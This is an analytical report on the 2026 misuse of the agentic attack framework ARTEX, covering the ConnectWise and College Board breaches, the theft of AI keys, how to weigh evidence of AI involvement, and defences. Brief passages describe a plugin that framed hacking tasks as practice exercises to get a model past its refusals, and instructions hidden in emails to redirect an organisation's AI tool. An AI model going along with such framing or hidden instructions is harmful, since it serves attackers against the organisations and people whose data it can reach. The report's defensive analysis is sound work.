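ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. Its Cloud Backup service helps protect data that customers keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so it has standing permission to enter their systems. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October attackers used the service's stolen credentials to get into systems where customers had installed it. ConnectWise shut down several services over the weekend of 17 October,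 after Microsoft and other companies warned of the attack.

It is unclear how many customers' systems the attackers entered. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants". A tenant is one organisation's separate area in a cloud service. "Reach" could mean entering a tenant or only trying to, which may explain why the FBI first wrote about access and later about attempted sign-ins. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* also refers to attempts. Reading "reach" as an attempt is safer because Microsoft says most of the group's targeting failed.

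Microsoft's other figures also measure effort more than success. Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, and more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone. At 2,900 a minute, agents would make that many attempts in less than 40 minutes. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout, which happens after too many wrong passwords. If that share also held on 11 October, only a little over 2,000 of the failed attempts ended in something other than a lockout.

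Agents that keep trying locked accounts are using a crude method. The stolen Cloud Backup credentials were more dangerous because customers' systems already trusted the service and the attackers did not need to guess a password.

Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it says has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. Network addresses that ConnectWise had published matched ones Microsoft had seen in its investigations of the group. Microsoft "assesses" that Storm-0940 was responsible (Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*). ConnectWise's chief executive was a little more cautious, saying that "it appears" a China state-aligned group was behind the attack (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*). The chief executive was relying partly on Microsoft's analysis, so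 the two statements are not independent.

The matching addresses link the attack to the group, but not to ARTEX. The main source for ARTEX's involvement is Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Microsoft runs the sign-in system for Microsoft 365, so it had an unusually good view of the attack. Wiz provides some corroboration, as it disclosed that the same group tried to use ARTEX against other software companies. However, security companies often share information before they publish, so Wiz's finding may not be fully independent.

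ConnectWise was part of a larger campaign. Microsoft says Storm-0940 had been breaching organisations since September, in sectors including government, defence, finance and energy. Most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations".

### AI keys and cryptocurrency exchanges

Amazon's report of 13 November describes groups that ran their attacks on AI accounts stolen from other users. Companies often connect their AI applications to outside models through programs such as LiteLLM and Dify, which hold the keys to the companies' accounts. The groups used ARTEX to search for these keys, then used the stolen keys to run their agents and find more. Greig quotes Amazon as calling this "a self-sustaining operation".

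A model provider charges the owner of a key for every call made with it, so a thief can run agents for free until the owner notices the bill and cancels the key.

Amazon detected the campaign through MadPot, its network of decoy servers, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. MadPot's recordings are good evidence of what the attackers tried to do, because nobody has a legitimate reason to steal keys from a decoy. But they cannot show how many real companies lost keys. Amazon also needed other evidence to know that stolen keys were being used in later attacks. Investigators can get it by leaving a key on a decoy and watching who uses it, but it is unclear whether Amazon did this.

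Amazon attributed the theft to "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups". In this field, "nexus" can cover anyone from a government employee to a criminal who happens to work in China.

Amazon also described a campaign against cryptocurrency exchanges. Exchanges usually have to verify their customers' identities, often by having them show an identity document and look into a camera. The attackers tried to pass this check with deepfakes (realistic fake images or video) generated in real time. An account opened in someone else's name would be useful for moving stolen money.

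The evidence for this campaign is thinner. Greig quotes one sentence about it, from Amazon's head of information security, which leaves out the exchanges' names and the result. ARTEX's role is also unclear, because the framework directs attacks on computer systems and does not produce video. It may have helped the attackers find weaknesses in the exchanges' verification systems while other software made the faces.

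### Attacks across many industries

McCarthy and Ramati named one of the dozen campaigns they are tracking "ARTEX-Harvester". Between late October and mid-November they connected it, "at varying confidence", to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator tried stolen logins, open file stores, and public pages for signing up and resetting passwords. In the one success they describe in detail, the operator used a stolen login to get into an organisation's private code, copied passwords and keys stored there, and gained administrator control of part of its cloud systems.

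The operator used more than 220 network addresses against a single target, switching addresses for almost every request. This would normally make it hard to tell that the same operator had attacked several organisations, but the agents numbered their tasks, and Wiz could match the numbers across victims. As an invented example, if a hospital's records contain tasks 4,010 to 4,060 and a retailer's records from an hour later contain tasks 4,061 to 4,090, the same operator very probably attacked both.

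The agents also labelled much of their work "pentest", short for penetration test. A careful human thief would be unlikely to leave such a label, so it is good evidence of an automated tool, but weaker evidence of ARTEX in particular. McCarthy and Ramati write that the attacks they have observed since late September involved ARTEX, its forks and renamed copies, and other tools with a similar design. The name "ARTEX-Harvester" therefore implies a more certain identification than they give.

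By the end of October, Wiz had linked nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms to agentic attacks. Companies had disclosed another twenty related incidents by 23 November. Some of these incidents may have involved frameworks other than ARTEX.

Another group appears to have used ARTEX for espionage. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on several high-value targets using ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. "PANDA" is CrowdStrike's label for groups it connects to China. CrowdStrike could identify one of the models, which makes its evidence slightly more credible because a victim's records rarely show which model an attacker used. In South Korea, the company learned which model was used from the attacker's own servers.

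VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940 may be the same group. Security companies name groups independently, and two names sometimes turn out to refer to the same people. Counting each name in these reports as a different attacker could therefore overstate the number of attackers.

Zscaler, another security company, reported on 21 October that attacks with ARTEX had hit dozens of industries in several countries, according to Greig. The FBI similarly listed ten affected sectors in November, including healthcare, energy and law. On 5 December it added that attacks using AI had targeted government and law enforcement since at least October, but this statement covers other frameworks as well as ARTEX.

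### Japan, the European Commission and the CIA

Attackers probably used ARTEX in Japan, but the available reports give little detail. Greig had connected the tool to attacks on Japanese financial institutions by 22 October, and in November described "national scandals" in both Japan and South Korea. Greig also cites a Wall Street Journal report linking a Chinese AI tool to hacks in Japan. Neither of Greig's articles names a Japanese victim or gives the amount of data lost. The FBI's November alert listed South Korea and ConnectWise among notable ARTEX campaigns, but not Japan. The FBI offered only examples, so Japan's absence is only weak evidence against attacks there, but the alert doesn't help in judging the Japanese cases either.

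The evidence that ARTEX was used against the European Commission is weaker still. Greig wrote on 30 November that ARTEX had caused international incidents in Japan and South Korea, prompting urgent warnings, "as well as in Europe". This could mean that ARTEX caused an incident in Europe, or only that there were warnings there. Greig's source for Europe is a story about the Commission confirming a cyberattack that used AI.

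Even on the first reading, an attack that used AI may not have used ARTEX. McCarthy and Ramati list several alternatives that attackers have used, including Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike, and some attackers build their own. It is therefore plausible but not established that the attack on the Commission used ARTEX.

The claim that hackers used ARTEX to target the CIA depends on one sentence in *High Schoolers Rejoice as the Company Responsible for SAT Tests Is Attacked* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore wrote on 1 December that this had "reportedly" happened in November, but did not say who reported it. The FBI's December announcement is loosely consistent with the claim because it mentions attacks on government, but it does not name an agency.

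"Targeted" may also mean very little, since strangers scan the public websites of well-known agencies all the time. An ARTEX operator could have AI agents probe the CIA's site in a few minutes without getting anywhere near its internal systems. Nothing in this report supports the belief that anyone used ARTEX to obtain CIA information.

### Neglected systems, suppliers and large numbers

In the South Korean case, the attacker got into one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check on applications, and into another through a system that supports employees working on mobile devices. The attacker did not need to break into either bank's main website. The programs that hold AI keys are similar, in that a small team may set one up to try out an idea and then forget who can reach it.

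This matches the FBI's view that ARTEX is good at finding systems that security staff watch less closely. However, the FBI may have based that view partly on the South Korean attacks, which it cites in the same alert, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Attacking through suppliers is a less consistent pattern. ConnectWise is a clear example, because one company's credentials gave the attackers a route into many others. The FBI also describes attackers using a vendor's stolen credentials to enter another organisation, and AI agents altering an organisation's system for distributing its iPhone apps. But the South Korean attacker targeted banks directly through their own services, and the people who stole AI keys took whatever they could find. Going through suppliers seems to be a choice some operators make, and one that was common before ARTEX.

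The most consistent feature of these cases is that the attackers targeted many organisations at once. The South Korean attacker, apparently working alone, targeted at least nine banks in about two weeks. The ConnectWise attackers tried thousands of tenants, and the ARTEX-Harvester operator attacked more than a dozen organisations in about three weeks. Most of these attempts failed, but each one costs an operator almost nothing, so the failures matter little.

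This evidence is biased toward careless attackers, because investigators find them more easily. The best evidence in the South Korean case comes from folders that the attacker left open. McCarthy and Ramati describe poor security as a trend among operators of these frameworks, many of whom never lock the console or change its default password. Attackers who hide their servers and remove the labels would be largely missing from the table, and they may choose different targets and succeed more often.

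### Who was behind the attacks

The operators ranged from a lone thief to groups that appear to serve a state. The South Korean attacker wanted to sell personal data. The groups Amazon reported wanted AI keys, which they could use themselves. Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA seem to have wanted intelligence and lasting access.

Most of the suspects have some connection to China. This is partly to be expected, because a Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX with a Chinese interface, and Chinese speakers probably heard about it first. The developer's nationality is not evidence of government involvement, and Greig reports that China's foreign ministry has denied knowledge of the incidents. An English translation appeared in October, so the early suspects may not be representative of more recent users.

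Press reports are often unclear about how close a group is to the Chinese government. Greig called the ConnectWise attackers "government-aligned" in October and "state-backed" in November. A government-aligned group attacks targets the government cares about, but it may not receive the government's money or orders. Microsoft's title refers to a "nation-state campaign", which is closer to "state-backed". But the matching network addresses can only connect Storm-0940 to the attack, so evidence of the group's ties to the state has to come from elsewhere.

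The attackers' motive affects the people whose data they took. After the attacks in South Korea, the country's Financial Services Commission warned customers about phishing and loan scams, which are likely when a thief is trying to sell the data. An espionage group has less reason to sell what it steals, so its victims may never see any fraud and may take much longer to learn that their data was stolen.

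## How strong is the evidence that AI tools were used?

College Board has not published any technical evidence that the intruders used AI. Its public case consists of one sentence on its incident page and several remarks to journalists, many of them from its spokesperson, Massie Ritsch. College Board may have much better evidence in its records, but for now outsiders can only examine how it worded the claim and how well the claim fits other known facts.

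### College Board's wording

| Date | Where | College Board's position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November | Its own incident page | A "preliminary assessment" that the activity "involved sophisticated AI tools" |
| 28 November | Press remarks, summarised by Inquisitr | Preliminary findings pointed to ARTEX |
| 28 November | BleepingComputer, summarised by Inquisitr and ThreatRoundup | The intruders used AI-powered tools to find the flaw in the sign-up page |
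| 29 November | NPR, quoted by Greig | The incident "has the markings of being facilitated by ARTEX" |
| 29 November | ABC News | "Markings of being facilitated by ARTEX or some other agentic AI attack framework" |
| 30 November | Associated Press | "Facilitated by an agentic AI attack framework like ARTEX" |
| 30 November | The New York Times, quoted by Landymore | "ARTEX or similar agent AI attack framework" |
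| 2 December | Its own incident page | The same sentence as on 27 November |

The remarks to NPR and ABC News match word for word through "ARTEX", so Greig may have quoted only the first part of the same sentence, which would explain why the NPR remark looks firmer. Together, the remarks of 29 and 30 November mean that investigators suspected an agentic attack framework and considered ARTEX a good candidate, which is a weaker claim than saying the tool was ARTEX.

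The statement to BleepingComputer is the most definite. Inquisitr and ThreatRoundup both report it without a hedge, although a summary can easily lose one.

On 2 December, after five more days of investigation, College Board still called its assessment preliminary and still did not name a tool on its page. It wrote only that attackers had recently used the same tools against "other major institutions worldwide", which it did not name. Marcelo and Gecker mention November attacks on an unclassified CIA system and on the FBI's national law enforcement database, but they do not connect either attack to ARTEX.

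Several headlines left out the uncertainty. Greig's headline and that of Broderick (2026), *College Board says ‘sophisticated AI tools’ were used in recent cyberattack*, omitted "preliminary" but attributed the claim to College Board. Arghire (2026), in *SAT Administrator College Board Breached in AI-Assisted Attack*, stated the claim as fact, as did Landymore, whose headline blamed "AI-Powered Hackers". ABC News kept the word "possible" and Marx kept "likely". The Associated Press didn't mention AI in its headline, but its first sentence says the hackers used "sophisticated AI tools", and the word "preliminary" appears only much later.

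Greig, Landymore, ABC News and the Associated Press all relied on College Board's page and its spokespeople for the claim that AI was used, so their articles amount to one source.

### The FBI's silence

Otto wrote on 30 November that the FBI had not publicly confirmed a link between ARTEX and the College Board breach. An FBI spokesperson declined to discuss the case with the Associated Press, and the bureau had not replied to ABC News by the evening of 29 November.

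The FBI's announcement of 5 December did not change this, as its description of recent campaigns does not mention College Board.

The FBI's silence about ARTEX is weak evidence against College Board's account. Investigators rarely discuss open cases, so the FBI would probably have said nothing whether or not it had found ARTEX. It did name ConnectWise in its 13 November alert, but nearly four weeks after the company had shut down services because of the attack. By 5 December, only eight days had passed since College Board's first statement.

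### AI, ARTEX and the people responsible

It takes different evidence to establish whether the intruders used AI, whether their tool was ARTEX, and who they were.

The claim that the intruders used AI covers everything from asking a chatbot to explain an error message to leaving the whole attack to a team of agents. It is probably true, because by late 2026 it would be slightly surprising if capable intruders had not used a language model for anything. But a claim this broad is little help in understanding the attack.

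College Board's suspicion of an agentic framework is more informative, and its records could support it. As an invented example, suppose the sign-up page received 900 requests from one network address in five minutes. The server rejected one request because it lacked a school code. Two seconds later, the next request included the code of a real school in Ohio. The server rejected that request because the teacher's email address did not belong to the school, and the next request used one that did. An ordinary scanner would not have used the error messages to correct its requests, and a person would have needed more than two seconds. Investigators who saw this pattern could reasonably suspect an AI agent. If they saw only 900 fast requests, they could infer that the intruder had used a program, but not that the program used AI.

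It is harder to see how College Board could know that AI tools found the vulnerability. A website sends some of its code to every visitor's browser, and an intruder can use a language model on their own computer to search that code for mistakes. College Board's records would then contain only the successful attack. The statement to BleepingComputer is therefore probably based on signs of trial and error at the sign-up page, unless investigators have obtained evidence from the intruders' servers.

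To show that the tool was ARTEX, investigators need a trace that other tools don't normally leave. The FBI's December announcement lists several. The word "artex" may appear in file names or in the user agent, a short label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. The FBI's example is "artex-auth-pentest". The agents may also give files related names numbered in sequence and create account names within seconds.

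Some of these traces would be much more useful as evidence than others. Few ordinary visitors to a College Board page would send a user-agent label containing "artex", so finding one would be strong evidence. Not finding one would prove much less, because a renamed copy may use a different word, and the FBI warns that attackers may change or fake their user agents after the first stage of an attack.

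Fast account creation is relevant here because the intruders reached the system that creates College Board accounts. The incident-response firm Arete has also observed fast account creation in ARTEX attacks. But College Board has not said that the intruders created any accounts, and spammers' programs have long been able to register accounts within seconds.

Investigators can also look for network addresses that earlier attackers used. The FBI's December list contains 102 of them (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI advises organisations to check each address against other evidence before acting on it, since cloud companies reassign addresses and the next user may be harmless. The November alert also contained indicators, so College Board's investigators had some to compare with their records from the first day of the investigation.

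If investigators had found the word "artex" in those records, College Board would have had less reason to add "or some other agentic AI attack framework". The addition suggests that, at the end of November, investigators were relying on behaviour that several frameworks share. But they may have had a specific match, and a lawyer may have preferred the looser wording.

Much less is public about who was responsible. College Board has not named a group and refers on its page only to "the actors". No group had claimed the breach when BleepingComputer reported on it. Even if the tool were proven to be ARTEX, there would still be a great many possible suspects.

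The reported statements about AI also concern only College Board's own systems. College Board has not said that AI tools were involved in the vendor's breach.

### Reasons to believe College Board

The best reason to take the claim seriously is that College Board and the outside experts it hired, unlike journalists, can read the server's records. Those records show the order and timing of the requests, which is where signs of an AI agent would be.

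College Board made the claim one day after users noticed the password resets, but it was not necessarily guessing. Arete describes ARTEX activity as "often noisy", with agents repeatedly probing the same interfaces. Wiz's researchers found that agents had labelled much of their own work as penetration testing. An investigator might notice signs like these within hours, long before anyone could establish what data the intruders had copied.

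The target also fits the suspected use of AI tools. The FBI considers ARTEX good at finding neglected systems. A sign-up page for teachers and college staff may well be neglected, since College Board's security team probably worries more about test scores and exam questions. The FBI also specifically urged organisations with self-service portals to act on its advice.

However, this description fits many systems. A large organisation may have dozens of neglected pages, and any intruder is more likely to get in through one of them than through a well-guarded page. The match would be stronger evidence of AI use if attackers without AI tools usually got in some other way.

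The timing also makes ARTEX plausible. The tool had spread widely since the summer, so an attack in late November was much more likely to involve it than one in August. If the intruders used an agentic framework, ARTEX is a reasonable first guess because it is the most common one in the Shadowserver Foundation's scans.

### Reasons for doubt

The way the attackers got in does little to show whether an AI agent or a person with a scanner carried out the attack. Attackers exploited sign-up pages long before AI agents existed, and the Canvas breach began in a similar way with no reported help from AI. Arete similarly found, in the case of ARTEX, that the attackers' basic behaviour remains consistent with earlier intrusions. It also found that exposed interfaces, guest accounts with too many permissions and weak login checks are still prominent targets, whether or not attackers use AI.

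College Board has also not published any indicators of compromise, so nobody outside the investigation can check the claim yet. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike described what it had found on the attacker's servers, and other researchers could assess it. College Board may have good reasons to wait. The FBI may have asked it to, and publishing a user agent would show the intruders what investigators had noticed.

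A breached organisation also has an interest in describing its attacker as advanced. Parents are more likely to forgive College Board for a breach by "sophisticated AI tools" than for a mistake in a sign-up page, and a court hearing a negligence claim may ask whether reasonable security would have stopped the attack. College Board could still be sincere, because people under pressure and with incomplete evidence tend to find the more flattering explanation convincing.

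This motive explains the word "sophisticated" better than it explains the mention of ARTEX. ARTEX is free and mostly exploits familiar mistakes. If the intruders did use it, they may have needed little skill, which may reflect worse on College Board's security. For an organisation that wanted only to seem unlucky, an unnamed foreign government would have been a better culprit to name. Still, many people will hear "AI" and assume that nobody could have stopped the breach.

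The timing of the FBI's alert on ARTEX is another reason for caution. The FBI published the alert two weeks before the breach, and *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that a post about it from the FBI's Dallas office had more than 5 million views by 17 November. Even an organisation acting in good faith will naturally compare an intrusion with a warning it has just seen, and it may see a resemblance that it would not have noticed before the alert.

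The same week shows how easily this can go wrong. Microsoft 365 had a widespread outage on 12 November, the day before the alert. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for hours, and on 16 November several large American banks had problems. The coincidence led to speculation that ARTEX was behind the disruption. Stanton found no evidence for this. The flights stopped because of faulty networking equipment, and Microsoft blamed a technical issue.

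College Board's case is considerably stronger than these rumours, because there was a real intrusion and there were records to examine. But the rumours about the outages show that people in November 2026 were ready to blame ARTEX for all sorts of problems.

### How much "markings" are worth

The value of a sign as evidence depends on how often it appears when no AI agent was involved. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 intrusions resembling College Board's used an agentic framework.

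General signs, such as fast requests and quick changes after an error, appear in 80% of the intrusions that used a framework. They also appear in 40% of those that didn't, because scanners are fast and some people write clever scripts. A specific sign, such as a label that only these frameworks are known to use, appears in 60% of the intrusions that used a framework and 2% of those that didn't.

| Evidence found | Intrusions with a framework | Intrusions without one | Chance that a framework was used |
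|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| General markings | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| Specific indicator | 180 | 14 | 93% |

General markings appear in 520 of the 1,000 intrusions, and 240 of those 520 (46%) used a framework. So although most attacks that use a framework have these markings, an intrusion with them is still slightly more likely not to have used one. The specific indicator is missing from many attacks that used a framework, but it is much better evidence when it appears because it is so rare in attacks that didn't.

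With general markings, the answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If frameworks were behind 60% of such intrusions, the same markings would raise the chance to 75%. The specific indicator would raise it to 98%, which is close to 93%. People who disagree about how common AI attacks were in November 2026 can therefore reasonably disagree about how strong College Board's "markings" are as evidence, but a specific indicator would bring them close to agreement.

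The chance that AI tools were used would also be lower if investigators had searched thoroughly for a specific indicator and found none. If they had found only general markings, it would fall from 46% to about 26%, assuming the two kinds of evidence are otherwise unrelated. College Board has not said whether its investigators made such a search.

The chance that the tool was ARTEX must be lower than the chance that it was any agentic framework. If ARTEX accounted for 70% of the attacks that used a framework, and the general markings were equally common with every framework, the 46% chance that a framework was used would imply about a 32% chance that it was ARTEX.

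These percentages are not estimates for the real breach. "Markings" could refer to either kind of evidence, but College Board's phrase "or some other agentic AI attack framework" fits general markings better, because a good specific indicator would usually identify the tool. A single user agent or file name from College Board's records, published with its date and time, would be stronger evidence than any number of further statements that the attack looked like the work of AI.

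## Which defences fit this kind of attack?

College Board can improve its defences without knowing whether its intruders used AI. ARTEX and similar frameworks mostly exploit familiar mistakes, so the measures that stop them would also stop a person using a scanner. But automation gives an organisation less time to find its mistakes, and much less time to respond once an attack begins.

### The official advice

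Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* describes some of the recommendations for organisations in the FBI's first alert on ARTEX, of 13 November. Several of these reflect the ConnectWise attack. The FBI advised organisations to review sign-ins by applications separately from other sign-ins, and to look for more than the listed network addresses. It advised against deleting a compromised application as a first response, because that can destroy evidence. It also asked victims to report unexpected connections to AI models and unusual bills for using them, which may mean that an intruder is running agents at the victim's expense.

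CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) came out around 1 December, too late to help College Board prevent the breach. It covers the whole class of frameworks and is closer to a standard security checklist. It advises organisations to take systems off the internet, install updates promptly and give each account only the access it needs. It also advises them to keep their logs on a separate system that intruders can't alter, and to name people who can carry out containment steps approved and tested in advance.

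On 5 December the FBI put more emphasis on speed. It recommended that software automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. It also recommended automated testing, and short-lived keys for programs instead of permanent ones. It added that if an organisation's own AI tool reads emails or invoices from outside, the tool should not be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval, because an attacker can hide instructions in those messages. The same would apply to an AI tool that a college uses to read families' tax documents.

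### How the main measures work

| Measure | Stage it mainly interrupts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing and testing every internet-facing page | Reconnaissance and getting in | A flaw that testers miss |
| Limiting what the registration system can read | Data theft | A route through another system |
| Rate limits | Reconnaissance and bulk copying | A slow attack, or one from many addresses |
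| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Getting in with a stolen password | A flaw in a page that needs no sign-in |
| Restricting and watching vendors' access | Moving from one organisation to another | Misuse that looks like normal work |
| Automatic isolation | Whatever would follow the alarm | An intrusion that sets off no alarm |

An organisation can't test a page it has forgotten, so it first needs a list of what it has online. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told Todd that every internet-facing application needs a named owner and recurring tests. Installing updates isn't enough, because no supplier will issue a patch for a mistake in code that an organisation wrote itself. AI agents reduce the time attackers need to spend looking for such mistakes. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that many custom applications have never had sustained testing, and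 that organisations were relying on attackers not having time for them.

The FBI advises against simply fixing flaws in order of a generic severity ranking. For example, a flaw that makes a sign-up page reveal the names of registered teachers might rank low, but it deserves urgent attention if the same page can also reach a database of aid applications.

To register a new user, a sign-up page only has to check whether the email address is already taken. A small separate program can do this and return only yes or no, while the page has no permission to read the accounts. An intruder who took over the page could then learn that Nadia Brandt has an account, but couldn't use the page's access to read her name or CSS Profile. This is probably the most valuable measure for a system like College Board's, because it still helps when testers have missed a flaw. It may also be one of the slowest to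 introduce if sign-ups, password resets and aid forms share old code.

AIAIAI.FYI's *FBI lists 102 IP addresses tied to AI-driven attacks* (2026) includes rate limits in its summary of the December advice. As an invented example, suppose a faulty sign-up page reveals one person's details per request. At 50 requests a second, an intruder could collect 70,000 people's details in 23 minutes. Limiting each network address to ten requests a minute would stretch this to almost five days. But an intruder with 220 addresses, about as many as the ARTEX-Harvester operator used against one target, would need only 32 minutes. Capping the whole page at 600 requests an hour would bring it back to almost five days, though the intruder could use up the allowance and shut out real teachers.

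Phishing-resistant sign-in usually means a passkey or a physical security key. The user's device stores a secret that it never sends, and uses it to answer a challenge from the website. The device answers only for the site's genuine address, so a copy of College Board's site would receive nothing useful. The protection is weaker if users who lose the device can get back in with an emailed link, because an intruder can request the same link.

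Restricting a vendor's access means giving it only the records and actions its work requires, for as short a time as possible. If a key expires after an hour, an intruder who finds it the next day can't use it. Hogue-Spears also suggests raising an alarm when a vendor's application signs in from outside the vendor's usual systems. The same precautions apply to the keys College Board's software uses to reach a vendor.

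### Three hours and the next morning

In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Suppose an attacker working at that speed breaks in at 10 p.m. and sets off an alarm ten minutes later. By 1 a.m., the attacker has administrator access and starts copying ten aid files a second.

If the security team reads its alerts at 8 a.m., the intruder has had seven hours to copy files and has taken 252,000. If someone on call sees the alarm at 10.30 p.m. but can't get permission to disconnect the system until 2 a.m., the intruder still copies 36,000. Software that isolates the system when the alarm sounds stops the attack before any copying begins. Hogue-Spears advises organisations to find out whether their approvals take longer than an intrusion. The delay could easily be longer on a holiday such as Thanksgiving, when College Board's users noticed the password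 resets.

The main drawback of automatic isolation is false alarms. On the morning of an SAT, a great many students sign in within a short time, which could look like an attack. If software responded by disconnecting the sign-in system, it would stop the test. It therefore seems sensible to automate narrow actions, such as revoking one key or closing a sign-up page, and to leave larger ones to an authorised person with a rehearsed plan, as CISA recommends.

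### Many attempts, many chances to notice

AI agents get results partly by trying many things, and each attempt can expose them. If each request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm, a person who sent 50 careful requests would set one off about 5% of the time, while agents that sent 5,000 would do so more than 99% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because an alarm that misses one request will usually miss similar ones.

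Alerts help only if someone acts on them, and TrustedSec writes that many security teams have come to accept repeated scanning as background noise. It suspects that bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, helped make this normal. It suggests clear rules on which systems researchers may test automatically and how fast, so that a team can block anyone who breaks them. The FBI found that attackers may label their traffic "authorized" or "security-scan", so these labels don't prove that a scan is permitted.

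The ConnectWise attack shows both the value and the limits of watching for large numbers of failed logins. According to Todd, the attackers tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. Microsoft logged more than 151,000 failures, about 460 per account, and no successes. The successful intrusion began on 15 October with the stolen Cloud Backup credentials. A team that watched only for failed passwords would have detected the guessing but missed this intrusion.

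### College Board's measures

Changing the passwords and ending sessions removed any access an intruder may already have had. This was the right response, but doing it a month earlier would probably have made little difference.

The one-time codes at sign-in protect accounts from now on, and they might have helped before the breach. An intruder who completed a password reset would still have needed the code, unless the flaw also offered a way around it. But the codes do not fix a flaw in the sign-up page, which people use before they have an account. Codes sent by email or text can also be phished, because people can be tricked into entering them on a fake site. Passkeys would be a sensible next step, starting with professional accounts, some of which probably give access to other people's records.

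Closing sign-ups blocks this kind of attack only while they stay closed. Before reopening them, College Board needs to repair the flaw, check other pages that share the same code and limit what the sign-up system can read. As of 2 December, its incident page did not mention any of this work.

The measures most likely to have helped beforehand are better testing, tighter limits on the sign-up page and an automatic response to unusual traffic. College Board may have had some of them. It is hard to judge how careless it was without knowing the flaw, since competent testing can miss some mistakes. The FBI's first alert also came less than two weeks before users noticed the resets, and the intrusion may have begun before the alert. College Board had too little time to test every page, though it may have had enough to add a rate limit to the most exposed ones.

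The right defence for the vendor depends on how the breaches were linked. If the intruders found a permanent key on College Board's servers, a short-lived one might have stopped them. If they used a direct connection, allowing College Board's server to deliver applications but not retrieve them would have helped. If they broke into the vendor separately, defences on College Board's own website would have made no difference, and the issue would be how well College Board chose and checked the vendor.

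### Should developers publish tools like ARTEX?

The misuse of ARTEX bears on an old dispute in security, over whether developers should publish working attack tools for anyone to download.

Defenders benefit from open publication. A school district that can't afford to hire testers can run a free tool against its own website. The FBI now recommends automated testing because occasional tests by people don't show how a system would withstand automated attacks. Defenders can also study public code to learn what traces it leaves. University researchers publish such tools too, and Lin and colleagues link to the code for ARTEMIS in their paper. But TrustedSec warns that running a framework adds an attack surface, so a district that leaves its console unsecured could end up less secure.

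One argument for limits is that attackers also get the tool. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that misuse of these frameworks lowers the skill an attacker needs. The benefits are also uneven. An attacker can exploit a flaw within minutes of finding it, while a district may need weeks to repair it. The districts with the weakest security are also probably the least likely to run the tool.

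Limits would do less against capable groups. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, that used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. They could presumably continue that work without it.

Less skilled criminals may depend more on access to the code, and small obstacles still seem to matter to them. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint said in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run these frameworks. Gray is watching for pay-per-use services that would run everything for the buyer. If those appear, keeping the code private will matter less than shutting down the services.

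The console counts in The Hacker News are good evidence that withdrawing a published tool doesn't work, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the developer had given ARTEX only to known testers from the start. Criminals might then have used one of several similar frameworks. According to Otto, Italy's cybersecurity agency found attackers using DeepSeek Harness with a plugin that instructed the model to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises.

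The developer could block the tool from attacking a website until the user proves control of it, for example by placing a particular file there. This works only if the developer keeps the code closed or runs the tool as a service, because anyone with the source code can delete the check.

On balance, there is a good case for developers releasing new and more capable frameworks first to testers whose identity they have checked, even though some small organisations would have to wait for a useful tool. It is too late to do this with ARTEX.
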